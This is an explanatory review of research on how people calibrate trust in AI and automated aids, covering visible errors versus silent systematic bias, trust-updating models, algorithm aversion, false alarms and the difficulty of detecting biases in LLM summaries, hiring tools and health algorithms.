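# Miscalibrated Trust in AI Systems: How Visible Errors and Undetected Bias Distort Reliance

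## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Trust in an AI system is miscalibrated when it is higher or lower than the system's reliability justifies. Psychologists and engineers have studied this problem since at least the 1980s, first with autopilots and process-control plants and more recently with language models and other software that advises people. Users seldom know how often a system makes mistakes. They judge it mostly by the mistakes they notice, and some kinds are much easier to notice than others.

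Suppose an analyst prepares briefings with two AI tools. One sometimes invents a source, and the analyst remembers searching for an article that turned out not to exist. The other writes readable summaries and cites only real documents, but it consistently underplays one kind of evidence, such as interviews that contradict official statistics. The analyst will probably trust the second tool more, though nothing in the analyst's experience shows which one does more damage to the briefings.

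An invented source is a *visible error*, an error that the user recognises immediately or once the outcome is known. The underplayed interviews are a *silent bias*, a slant in the system's output that the user has not noticed.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar machinery. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent (human or machine) will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something.

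Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See prefer to define it as an attitude because this separates trust from behaviour. They use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour, so a researcher who equates trust with behaviour may mistake a busy operator for a distrustful one. Researchers still confuse these definitions. For example, *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) credits Lee and See with the "willingness to be vulnerable" definition, which Lee and See quote from earlier work by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman.

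*Reliance* is whether a person follows, checks or ignores a system's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a decision people make case by case. *Trustworthiness* belongs to the system and does not depend on how users feel about it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, uses the word for properties such as competence and reliability.

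Trust and reliance do not always occur together. A person may trust a system but not rely on it, and Lee and See give lack of time as one cause. For example, a plant operator may intend to switch on a trusted automatic controller, but have no time to engage it before the situation changes, and so work the pump by hand. Raees and Papangelis note that people may also have to rely on a system that they do not trust highly. An insurance clerk whose employer has shut down the old search system, for instance, must find files with the new one, however poor its record.

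Trust and reliance usually move together. In a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. But other factors also affect reliance. Lee and See report that operators who are confident in their own skill and have little trust in the machine tend to favour manual control. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who look for health information with language models, cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed people's reliance on AI systems but not their trust. A trust questionnaire is therefore a weak predictor of what people will do with a particular piece of advice.

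### What trust rests on, and how well it fits

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its record, reliability and predictability. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is what its designers built it for. People also infer one kind from another. An analyst who has seen a tool do well on ten reports may conclude that its method is sound, and one who has read only the maker's description may expect good performance before seeing any. Trust in a new system often starts from its purpose because the system has no record yet.

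A user's record of a tool's performance contains only what the user has observed, so it leaves out any bias the user has not noticed. Knowing the tool's process can reveal that bias in advance, which is why process matters for the analyst's problem. Someone who learns that a tool reads only the opening pages of each document can work out what its summaries will miss, even without having noticed an omission.

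*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Lee and See plot capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below it. For AI advice, the relevant capability is reliability on the task at hand, because a tool can be good at translating reports but poor at weighing them.

*Resolution* is how finely trust follows changes in capability. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which players share a puzzle-sorting job with an automated agent and report their trust at intervals. The agent can handle 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the pieces in time. The paper is a plan and gives no results, but suppose a player's trust went from 48 to 50 to 52 on a hundred-point scale as the agent's capability rose through those levels. The player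 would look perfectly calibrated at the middle level, but the resolution would be very poor, and the player would give too much work to the weak agent and too little to the strong one.

*Specificity* is whether trust attaches to the right component or situation. Lee and See divide it into functional specificity, which is whether trust distinguishes one function of the system from another, and temporal specificity, which is whether trust changes when the circumstances do. The operators in Muir and Moray's pasteurisation study showed some functional specificity. When they came to distrust one function of a component, the distrust spread to another function of the same component but not to independent components. A language model appears to its user as a single component, so if this result carries over, an analyst who catches an invented citation may also trust the same tool's translations less,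 even if they are excellent.

FORRT's public record of replication attempts lists one replication of Muir and Moray's study and marks it as failed. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant in software, tested it with twelve male students and later with a group of engineering students, and could not confirm the original account of how trust develops over time. The results differ mainly on which qualities of the machine predict trust at each stage. This does not directly overturn the finding that distrust spreads, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on one small experiment from the 1990s.

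### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called the two ways reliance can go wrong *misuse* and *disuse*. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly and make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so risked losing the benefits.

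When a system gives advice, *over-reliance* means following it when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right and one's own judgement is worse. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other evidence, contributes to over-reliance. So does *complacency*, which is reduced checking of a system that one believes to be reliable. Under-reliance can stem from *algorithm aversion*, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

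Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse and attribute them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs in one check out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1 per cent of the healthy cases. In a thousand checks it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false, even though the alarm is right in 99 per cent of all checks. The Royal Majesty's crew had the opposite experience, in which a serious error continued for a day without anyone acting on it.

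Raising or lowering trust is therefore not a sensible goal in itself. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* warns that lowering trust may lead people to avoid a system altogether without helping them judge its advice any better.

### Random error and systematic bias

Two tools estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. One returns 90 or 110 with equal probability, so its error is *random error*. The other always returns 104. It has a *systematic bias*, which means its errors are in the same direction across similar cases.

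For a single estimate, the biased tool is better because it misses by 4, while the other tool typically misses by 10. Averaging enough estimates reverses the order. If the other tool's random errors are independent, the typical error (the standard deviation) of an average of *n* estimates is 10/√*n*, which is 5 for four estimates, about 3.8 for seven and 1 for a hundred. The average of a hundred estimates from the biased tool is still 104. The mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is 100/*n* for the other tool and always 16 for the biased one, so the other tool is better from seven estimates onward.

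The same is true of totals. The steady tool looks more dependable in any single district, but when an analyst adds up its figures for a hundred districts, the total will be off by exactly 400. The erratic tool's total will typically be off by about 100, because most of its errors cancel out.

A constant error does little harm once users know about it, because they can subtract it. Lee and See report that in process-control experiments a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large constant one, and that trust can develop despite a systematic fault if operators find a way to control for it. Jieun Lee's replications suggest that the type of failure matters less than Lee and See report, with relatively small effects on trust. In both cases the operators could see readings from the plant, whereas users who see no sign of a bias can't correct for it.

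In everyday discussion of AI, "bias" tends to mean unfairness between groups of people. Here it means any consistent lean, including that kind of unfairness. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) studies such unfairness, and distinguishes summaries that systematically leave out certain groups from summaries that fabricate or misattribute what members of a group said. This distinction is similar to the one between the analyst's two tools. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025) examines whether language models lose or distort age-related information when they summarise medical evidence. Losing that information could matter a good deal to a doctor with elderly patients.

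Bias can also be unrelated to groups, as when a model overstates how broadly a finding applies. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and three did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may well have changed, but the error is still instructive because a finding reads more smoothly without its limits.

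Bias can also be slight. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how closely summaries matched different parts of their source texts. Average similarity to the beginning ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 across models and datasets, compared with 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. Nobody would detect a gap that small by reading one summary, and finding it took a comparison across many texts.

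### Why calibration needs feedback

To calibrate trust in a system, a person has to find out how often it was right. This requires *ground truth*, the correct answer established independently of both the user and the system. Some occupations provide much more of it than others.

A weather forecaster who announces a 70 per cent chance of rain knows by the next evening whether it rained. Because the weather does not depend on the forecast, the forecaster learns the outcome every time. If it rained on only 50 of 100 days with a 70 per cent forecast, the forecasts overestimated the chance of rain, and the forecaster can correct them.

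Someone who uses an AI tool to summarise documents may never find out what a summary left out. A manager may complain about a wrong date or a dead reference, but a reader who has seen only the summary cannot tell what it omitted. Checking for omissions means reading the documents, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, turn this point into a general objection. They argue that calibration presupposes an oracle that can judge whether the system's outputs are correct. Such an oracle exists for well-defined problems, such as which of two paths is shorter. But they hold that the correct answer is unknowable for most open-ended decisions, where the goals and options are unsettled, and that researchers have applied calibration beyond its scope. Summarising falls between these cases. Peters and Chin-Yee could determine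 whether a summary overstated a finding by checking the original. However, there may be no agreed answer to how much weight the contradicting interviews deserved in the analyst's briefing, in which case the objection holds.

Even where ground truth exists, users may get only *selective feedback*, meaning that they learn the outcomes of only some cases, often depending on the decision made. A bank that refuses a loan on a tool's advice never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Lee and See describe a similar loop in automation, in which people who distrust a system tend not to use it and so learn little that could change their minds, while people who trust it highly may monitor it less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

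The *noticing rate*, *d*, is the share of a system's errors that its user notices. It depends as much on the kind of error as on the user's diligence. For the analyst, *d* is high for invented sources, since a search exposes most of them. It is low for the interviews the tool underplayed, and will stay low until the analyst reads some of what the tool read.

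## How people change their trust after an error they see

A user who believes a tool is right nine times in ten has reason to trust it less after catching it in a mistake. How much less depends on how well the user already knew the tool.

The *beta distribution*, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, gives a benchmark for how much one error should lower trust. Its two parameters work like counts of past successes and failures. Beta(9,1) represents nine successes and one failure. Its mean is 9/10, so a user with this distribution expects the tool to be right 90 per cent of the time. Another failure changes the distribution to Beta(9,2) and lowers the mean to 9/11, or about 82 per cent. A user with Beta(90,10) also expects 90 per cent but has ten times as much experience, so another failure lowers the mean only to 90/101, or about 89 per cent.

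For the less experienced user, one more correct answer raises the mean estimate from 0.90 to 10/11, or about 0.91. A failure lowers it by about nine times as much, even though this user gives both outcomes equal weight. Each outcome moves the estimate one eleventh of the way toward 1 (for a success) or 0 (for a failure), and 0.90 is much farther from 0 than from 1.

The benchmark assumes that the user sees every outcome, that the tool's accuracy stays the same, and that every error is equally informative. It also uses probabilities, whereas most experimenters ask people to rate their trust on a scale, so a 20-point drop on a questionnaire does not necessarily mean a 20-point drop in expected accuracy.

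### Larger steps down than up

A simple rule comes closer to how people seem to behave. Let trust *T* run from 0 to 1, and let it move a fixed fraction of the way toward each outcome:

- after a success, new trust = *T* + *u*(1 − *T*)
- after a failure, new trust = *T* − *vT*

Updating is *asymmetric* when *v* is larger than *u*. If *u* is 0.05 and *v* is 0.15, one failure lowers trust from 0.90 to about 0.77, and restoring it takes 17 successes in a row. If both fractions were 0.05, trust would fall to about 0.86 and recover after eight successes in a row. A tool that is right 90 per cent of the time fails about once in ten uses, so under the asymmetric rule trust rarely recovers before the next failure. It stays around 0.75, well below the tool's accuracy, even though the user sees every outcome.

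The rule also differs from the benchmark in that its fractions never shrink, whereas a beta learner takes smaller steps as experience builds up. Under the rule, a long good record therefore doesn't reduce the effect of a later error on trust.

Several experiments have found that an automated aid's failures change people's trust more than its successes do. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 participants studied a series of images and then tried to recognise them over 40 trials with the help of an automated aid. Their trust changed more from one trial to the next when the aid failed than when it succeeded. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a simulated process with help from a fault-diagnosis aid. They varied how long people worked with the aid before it failed, and whether it was the aid's first or second failure. Failures affected trust, complacency and automation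 bias more strongly than correct recommendations did.

These results do not establish that *v* is larger than *u*, because anyone who expects a system to be right most of the time will react more to failures, as the beta learner does. To demonstrate asymmetric updating, a researcher has to divide each change in trust by the distance trust could have moved and compare the fractions. The raw number of points lost or gained depends on that distance as well as on any bias.

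Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, model trust as a product of ordinary memory, without any special rule for trust. Their participants searched aerial images for a red circle and could choose between an automated assistant, which pointed to the target at once but was right only 70 per cent of the time, and a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. The model stores each experience as a set of cues, a choice and an outcome, and gives more weight to experiences that are recent, frequent or similar to the present case. Its choices matched people's decisions to rely on the assistant well, and its internal estimate of the assistant's reliability resembled their ratings.

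Trust can recover after an error. Lee and See describe work on process control in which a fault reduced trust most at first, and the effect then faded exponentially. An equation with this pattern accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in operators' reliance. Trust recovered after a temporary fault, but after a permanent one it kept declining until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. Lee also found that error-free operation restored trust after a failure, but people who stop using a system don't see it perform well.

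### What people do after seeing a system fail

Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in their pasteurisation plant's automation significantly reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's output. This reaction can be reasonable, because a harmless error is still evidence about competence and the next one may cause harm. Apart from a few such cases, operators' trust changed very little with experience.

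Lee and See contrast small unpredictable faults with large constant ones and cite the same experiments by Muir and Moray, but the contrast needs better support. Muir and Moray stress competence in their summary of the results and do not mention the contrast. Lee concluded from her replications that users attend more to whether a failure carries a critical risk than to its type.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even if it was reliable, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err.

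The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve it. Later authors sometimes describe this result more favourably. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, cite it as evidence that information about a system's errors helps users avoid both over-reliance and disuse. But because the explanation increased reliance on good and bad aids alike, it improved calibration only for the good ones, which matters for anyone who writes warnings about a system's errors.

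*Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments and gave the phenomenon its name. In five studies, participants forecast outcomes such as how well MBA students would perform. They first saw forecasts by a statistical model, a person, both or neither, and then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

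This is harder to reconcile with the beta benchmark than a simple drop in trust would be. The participants were choosing between the model and a human forecaster, and those who had seen both had seen the model make smaller errors. They had reason to expect more errors from the model, but that didn't justify preferring the human.

### Errors that look easy to avoid

People judge a system more harshly when it fails at something they find easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids*, asked participants to detect targets with an imperfect aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In another, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and its errors were either misses or false alarms. In both experiments, participants who saw the aid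 err on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials.

The inference behind this can be sound. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that an aid is competent and a 10 per cent chance that it is poor, with the following error rates:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Competent aid | 1% | 20% |
| Poor aid | 20% | 40% |

A poor aid is twice as likely as a competent one to make an error on a hard task, so by Bayes' rule, seeing such an error should lower a user's estimate of the chance that the aid is competent from 90 to 82 per cent. Because a poor aid is twenty times as likely to make an error on an easy task, seeing that error should lower the estimate to 31 per cent. The user's estimate of the aid's accuracy on hard tasks should then fall from 78 to 76 per cent after an error on a hard task, and to 66 per cent after an error on an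 easy one. A single error on an easy task therefore justifies a much larger drop in trust, even when the user is judging how well the aid will do on hard tasks.

The calculation depends on the assumption that an aid that fails at easy tasks is also worse at hard ones. This is reasonable for a human colleague, but different tasks may be difficult for a machine, so it can miss an obvious target and still detect a faint one. In the experiment where the aid missed targets only on easy trials, its detection of difficult targets was unimpaired. The assumption therefore misled participants about the aid on the trials where they needed its help.

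The comparison with one's own ability also affects trust from trial to trial. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports a *contrast effect*, in which trust depends on how the aid's performance compares with the user's own, and an *outcome bias*, in which it depends on whether the final answer was right. An aid's failure tends to reduce trust more when the user also ends up with the wrong answer, although the quality of the advice is the same either way. Lee and See describe a similar pattern in a study of a car navigation aid. Its errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident they could find the way themselves.

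### False alarms and misses

A warning system can sound when nothing is wrong or stay silent when something is. These errors bear on different decisions. Joachim Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, distinguished *compliance*, acting on an alarm, from *reliance*, taking its silence to mean that all is well. His "reliance" is narrower than the usual sense.

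After several false alarms, people respond more slowly to the next alarm or ignore it, since it may mean nothing. Lebiere and colleagues cite a study of anaesthesia in which health care workers perceived many alarms as false and ignored them. When a system misses a problem, people learn that silence may be unsafe and have reason to watch the instruments themselves, which takes attention from other work. At the same overall error rate, an operator can therefore end up ignoring alarms or constantly checking the instruments, depending on whether the errors are mostly false alarms or misses.

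The benchmark suggests why false alarms might do more harm to trust than misses. Suppose that in a thousand checks a system has sounded ten alarms, nine of them correct, and has stayed silent 990 times, with one miss. Another false alarm lowers the estimated reliability of an alarm from 0.90 to 0.82, while another miss lowers that of silence by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Because alarms are rare, each one changes the estimate more. A miss can still matter more than a false alarm if its consequences are worse, since one missed fire may do more harm than a hundred unnecessary evacuations.

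*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), from the University of Illinois, tested whether people's response to alarms (compliance) is separate from their trust in a system's silence (reliance). Participants tracked a target and monitored a system with an automated diagnostic aid. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms affected both compliance and reliance, while misses appeared to affect only reliance. This only partly supports Meyer's distinction, because people who stopped believing the alarms also became less willing to trust the system when it was quiet.

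Madhavan and colleagues found similar effects for misses and false alarms, possibly because of their task. Participants gave an answer about a possible target on every trial, so a false alarm did not interrupt them as it would an operator with other work to do. The evidence does not show that false alarms always reduce trust more than misses do.

### When the error comes, and how serious it is

If a system's accuracy is constant, the order of its successes and failures should not matter, because one error in fourteen attempts is the same evidence whether it comes at the beginning or the end. Sanchez observed in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* that earlier researchers had concentrated on the error rate and paid almost no attention to when errors occur.

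*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 364 participants. Each played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children from harmful images. They saw an AI classify 14 images, with either no errors or one error at the beginning, at the end or at a random point, and then rated their trust on a five-point scale. Every error was a false positive, meaning the AI flagged something harmless. A separate group of 117 people had already rated the severity of each candidate error.

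A severe error on the last image produced the lowest average trust, 2.72, compared with 3.35 for a mild error in the same place. Position alone mattered much less, with averages of 3.11 for an error on the first image and 3.01 for one on the last. Among only the people who saw an error, the effects of timing and severity were each still just significant, but there was weaker evidence that severe errors were especially damaging when they came late (*p* = 0.08).

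The researchers found significant differences between particular conditions only in the military setting, where a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. The 0.55-point drop in the social media setting was not significant. But the setting had no significant overall effect, and a significant result in one setting but not the other does not show that the settings differ. Some moderators forgave an early mistake. One said the classifier went "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool" during the session.

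The memory model suggests how large a timing effect could be without any special reaction to late errors. In a simplified version, an experience from *t* trials ago has a weight of 1/√*t*. After 14 trials with one failure, a person who weighted experiences this way would estimate the system's accuracy at 0.96 if the failure came first and 0.84 if it came last. A person who weighted all trials equally would estimate 0.93 in both cases. Giving recent results more weight is sensible when a system may have changed, for example after a software update, but is a mistake when it has not.

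Freel and colleagues measured trust once, immediately after the final image, so a late error was still fresh and no later performance could offset it. Over longer periods, early errors may matter more. Lee and See report that people continue to trust and use a system less if it started out unreliable, even after it improves. In a companion robot experiment cited by Freel and colleagues, severe early errors did more damage than severe late ones. Freel and colleagues also point out that a company could exploit the effect of late errors by arranging a system's outputs so that a session ends well, which would raise trust without making the system more accurate.

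### When an AI corrects a human adviser

People also see AI catch mistakes made by others, such as doctors, lawyers or financial advisers. Kim and colleagues studied who gains and who loses trust when this happens. In a simulated advising session, 157 participants acted as students preparing a course schedule. In some conditions, the student's choices included an invalid course, which the adviser at first missed. Then either the adviser found the problem in a rule book, the adviser asked an AI assistant to check, or an AI assistant monitoring the session flagged it automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

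Participants trusted the adviser less after an error in all three arrangements. On a 100-point scale, average trust without an AI was 84.6 when there was no error and 63.9 when there was one. When the adviser called on the AI to check, the figures were 83.3 and 67.3. With automatic monitoring, trust after an error was 72.6. Participants also said they would be less likely to use the adviser again after an error. The drop in trust appeared smallest under automatic monitoring, but the differences between arrangements were not statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out modest ones.

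Participants who watched the AI catch the human adviser's error did not rate the AI significantly higher than those who saw it with nothing to correct. Kim and colleagues suggest that people continued to hold the adviser responsible and may have seen the AI's check as a routine procedure. Under the beta benchmark, a simpler possible explanation is that participants already expected the AI to be right. If so, one more success would barely raise their estimate of the AI, while the error could considerably lower their estimate of the adviser. Distinguishing these explanations would require an AI that people initially doubted.

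The AI in this experiment was always correct, but participants could not check it, so a mistaken correction would have looked the same to them. In ordinary use, an AI that wrongly corrects a competent adviser might therefore damage trust in the adviser just as much, although no one has shown this with this design.

### Do people overreact?

A large drop in trust after an error does not prove that the user overreacted. The drop can be reasonable when the user has little experience of the system, or when the error reveals a lack of basic competence. It can also follow from high expectations. Suppose a user is 80 per cent sure that a tool never errs at a certain task, and thinks that otherwise it is right 70 per cent of the time. The user therefore expects 94 per cent accuracy. A single error rules out perfection, so the estimate falls to 70 per cent. The user revised the estimate correctly,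 but the initial expectation was unrealistic. Lee and See cite evidence that people sometimes expect automation to be perfect and abandon it when it is not.

Choices that leave people worse off are better evidence of overreaction. The clearest case is the participants who watched the model beat a human forecaster and still preferred the human. Even their preference was partly defensible. Many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants believed that people learn from their mistakes and improve with practice, and that the model would not. If that were true of these forecasters, a mistake by the model would be a worse sign than the same mistake by a person. But the person would have to improve enough to overtake the model, and the participants had no evidence of that.

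Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite tendency. People in their experiments made numerical judgements, such as estimating someone's weight from a photograph or forecasting a song's popularity, then received advice and could revise their answers. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice. Someone who first says 160 pounds, receives the advice 180 and settles on 170 has moved halfway. People moved further when they believed the advice came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting expertise.

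The two sets of findings are largely compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while algorithm aversion in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies appeared mainly after people had seen the model perform. Dzindolet and colleagues' students viewed the aid favourably until they saw it make errors. The tasks also differed, since people commit less when they can adopt advice in part than when they must stake all their pay on one forecaster.

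Later reviewers have looked for the conditions that produce each response. Burton, Stein and Jensen (2020), in *A systematic review of algorithm aversion in augmented decision making*, examined 61 articles and traced aversion to causes including false expectations of algorithms, a wish to keep control of the decision, and poor incentives to use the advice. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020), in *Why are we averse towards algorithms?*, found that the response varies with the algorithm's performance and perceived capabilities, whether it advises or acts by itself, and the expertise of the human alternative. This suggests that people have no fixed attitude to algorithms in general. Researchers who let participants see errors measure trust at a different stage of experience from those who withhold outcomes, so they should expect different results.

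## Why some errors are noticed and others are not

In most experiments on how people react to an AI system's errors, researchers made sure participants saw the errors. Ordinary users have to find them themselves, by checking the system's output or running into the consequences.

The noticing rate, *d*, is easier to understand as the product of two chances. Let *c* be the chance that a user checks an output that contains an error, and *r* the chance that the check reveals the error. If checking is the only way to find errors, then

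*d* = *c* × *r*

Suppose an analyst checks 30 per cent of the faulty briefings that an AI tool produces. If a check exposes an invented source 95 per cent of the time but an underplayed interview only 5 per cent of the time, the analyst notices 28.5 per cent of the invented sources and 1.5 per cent of the underplayed interviews. Checking twice as many briefings would raise these figures to 57 and 3 per cent. More checking therefore catches many more invented sources but few more underplayed interviews, which need a different kind of check.

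Errors can also come to light later. If *o* is the chance that an outcome exposes an error that checking missed, then

*d* = *cr* + (1 − *cr*)*o*

If readers report half of the invented sources that reach them, the analyst will eventually learn of about 64 per cent of all the invented sources. Readers cannot report that an interview is missing if they have never heard of it, so *o* is close to zero for that error.

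Because *c* concerns only faulty outputs, a user who rarely checks can still catch most errors if the faulty outputs look suspicious.

### Errors that take many cases to see

One check usually exposes an invented citation, a wrong date or a program that crashes, so *r* is close to 1 for these errors.

A systematic bias may leave no trace in any single case. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 50 per cent of the applicants in one group and 45 per cent of equally qualified applicants in another. There will be a plausible reason for each rejection, so a manager can detect the bias only by comparing rates. A standard formula gives the number of applicants needed in each group:

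*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.50 and 0.45, *n* is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 applicants per group.

A manager who sees 20 applicants from each group every month would need six and a half years to detect this bias. After 100 applicants from each group, the disfavoured group would still have done at least as well as the other about a quarter of the time. Larger biases are much easier to find, because the number of applicants needed falls with the square of the gap. Detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 385 applicants per group, and a gap of 20 points about 90. All of this assumes that the manager keeps records, can tell which applicants are equally qualified, and thinks to compare these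 two groups.

Researchers can do better than the manager because they can submit the same case twice with one detail changed, which removes the ordinary differences between cases that make the manager's task so slow. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) used this method in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* to test whether eleven language models favour AI-related options. They took pairs of otherwise similar jobs from US labour records and asked the models to estimate the salaries. Changing an ordinary job title to an AI-related one, and nothing else, raised the estimate by about 10 per cent, whereas the AI jobs in the records paid only 2.7 per cent more than their matches.

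Someone who asks a model once what a machine-learning engineer earns will get a believable figure. It may be somewhat high, but many honest guesses are too. On average, the models overestimated salaries by 11 per cent for AI jobs and by 3.5 per cent for the matched non-AI jobs.

Trabelsi and colleagues also asked the models for five ranked recommendations on what to study, which career to pursue, where to invest and what sort of company to start. At least one AI option appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, usually in first place. The researchers call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists.

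Language models also tend to favour their own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models produce their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was in wide use. When the models then evaluated the résumés, they preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. On the researchers' measure, the bias ranged from 67 to 82 per cent across major models. A recruiter would see only a shortlist of well-written résumés, which is what a good screening tool should produce. The evidence of bias would be among the rejected applications, which a recruiter using a tool to save time has little reason to read.

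Testers can also miss a bias if they word a question only one way. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, asked ten models whether they agreed with a claim, such as that remote work is better than office work, and then whether they agreed with its reverse. In 43,200 responses on six workplace topics and in twelve languages, all ten models leaned the same way on each topic. They rejected the claims they disfavoured more strongly than they endorsed the opposite claims, so a tester who used only one version would have misjudged how strongly the models leaned. The researchers also found a one-sided error in their own scoring, which had counted some disagreements in Russian, Arabic, Bengali and French as neutral. It affected almost 5 per cent of responses and made the leanings look weaker than they were.

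### When outcomes do not expose the error

A well-known bias of this kind comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that gave patients risk scores to help US hospitals choose who received extra care. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, so a Black patient had to be more ill to qualify. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have seen the disparity, which the researchers found by comparing scores with the medical records of almost 50,000 patients.

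Waiting for outcomes would not necessarily have revealed the bias, because the algorithm predicted the wrong outcome. Its designers used future health care costs as a stand-in for illness. But the US health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients have poorer access to care. Patients with the same score later had similar costs whatever their race, so anyone who compared predicted with actual costs would have concluded that the algorithm was working well.

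People may also fail to learn from relevant outcomes. The psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues gave physicians an AI system that classified fictitious patients as highly or only slightly sensitive to a treatment. In fact, all the patients responded equally, and the physicians received enough feedback to discover this. According to the trade publication DHInsights, they did not correct for the error. In a second experiment, patients recovered at the same rate with and without the treatment, but the physicians still believed that it worked. They did no better than lay participants in an earlier study. The physicians faced a smaller version of the hiring manager's problem, because they could discover that the treatment was useless only by comparing recovery rates with and without it.

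### Fluency, length and stated confidence

Readers often judge whether a text is accurate by how well it is written. This can be a fair guide with human authors, because people who do not know a subject often write about it vaguely. It is less reliable with language models, which can describe an imaginary court case as smoothly as a real one.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements by language models. Of those who used such models, 68 per cent said they had come across these errors, 18 per cent said they had not, and 14 per cent were unsure. More than half of those who had come across errors said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content, a clue that doesn't help with well-written errors. One of the unsure respondents wrote, "I haven't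 noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." The 18 per cent who said they had seen no errors may also have been affected without noticing.

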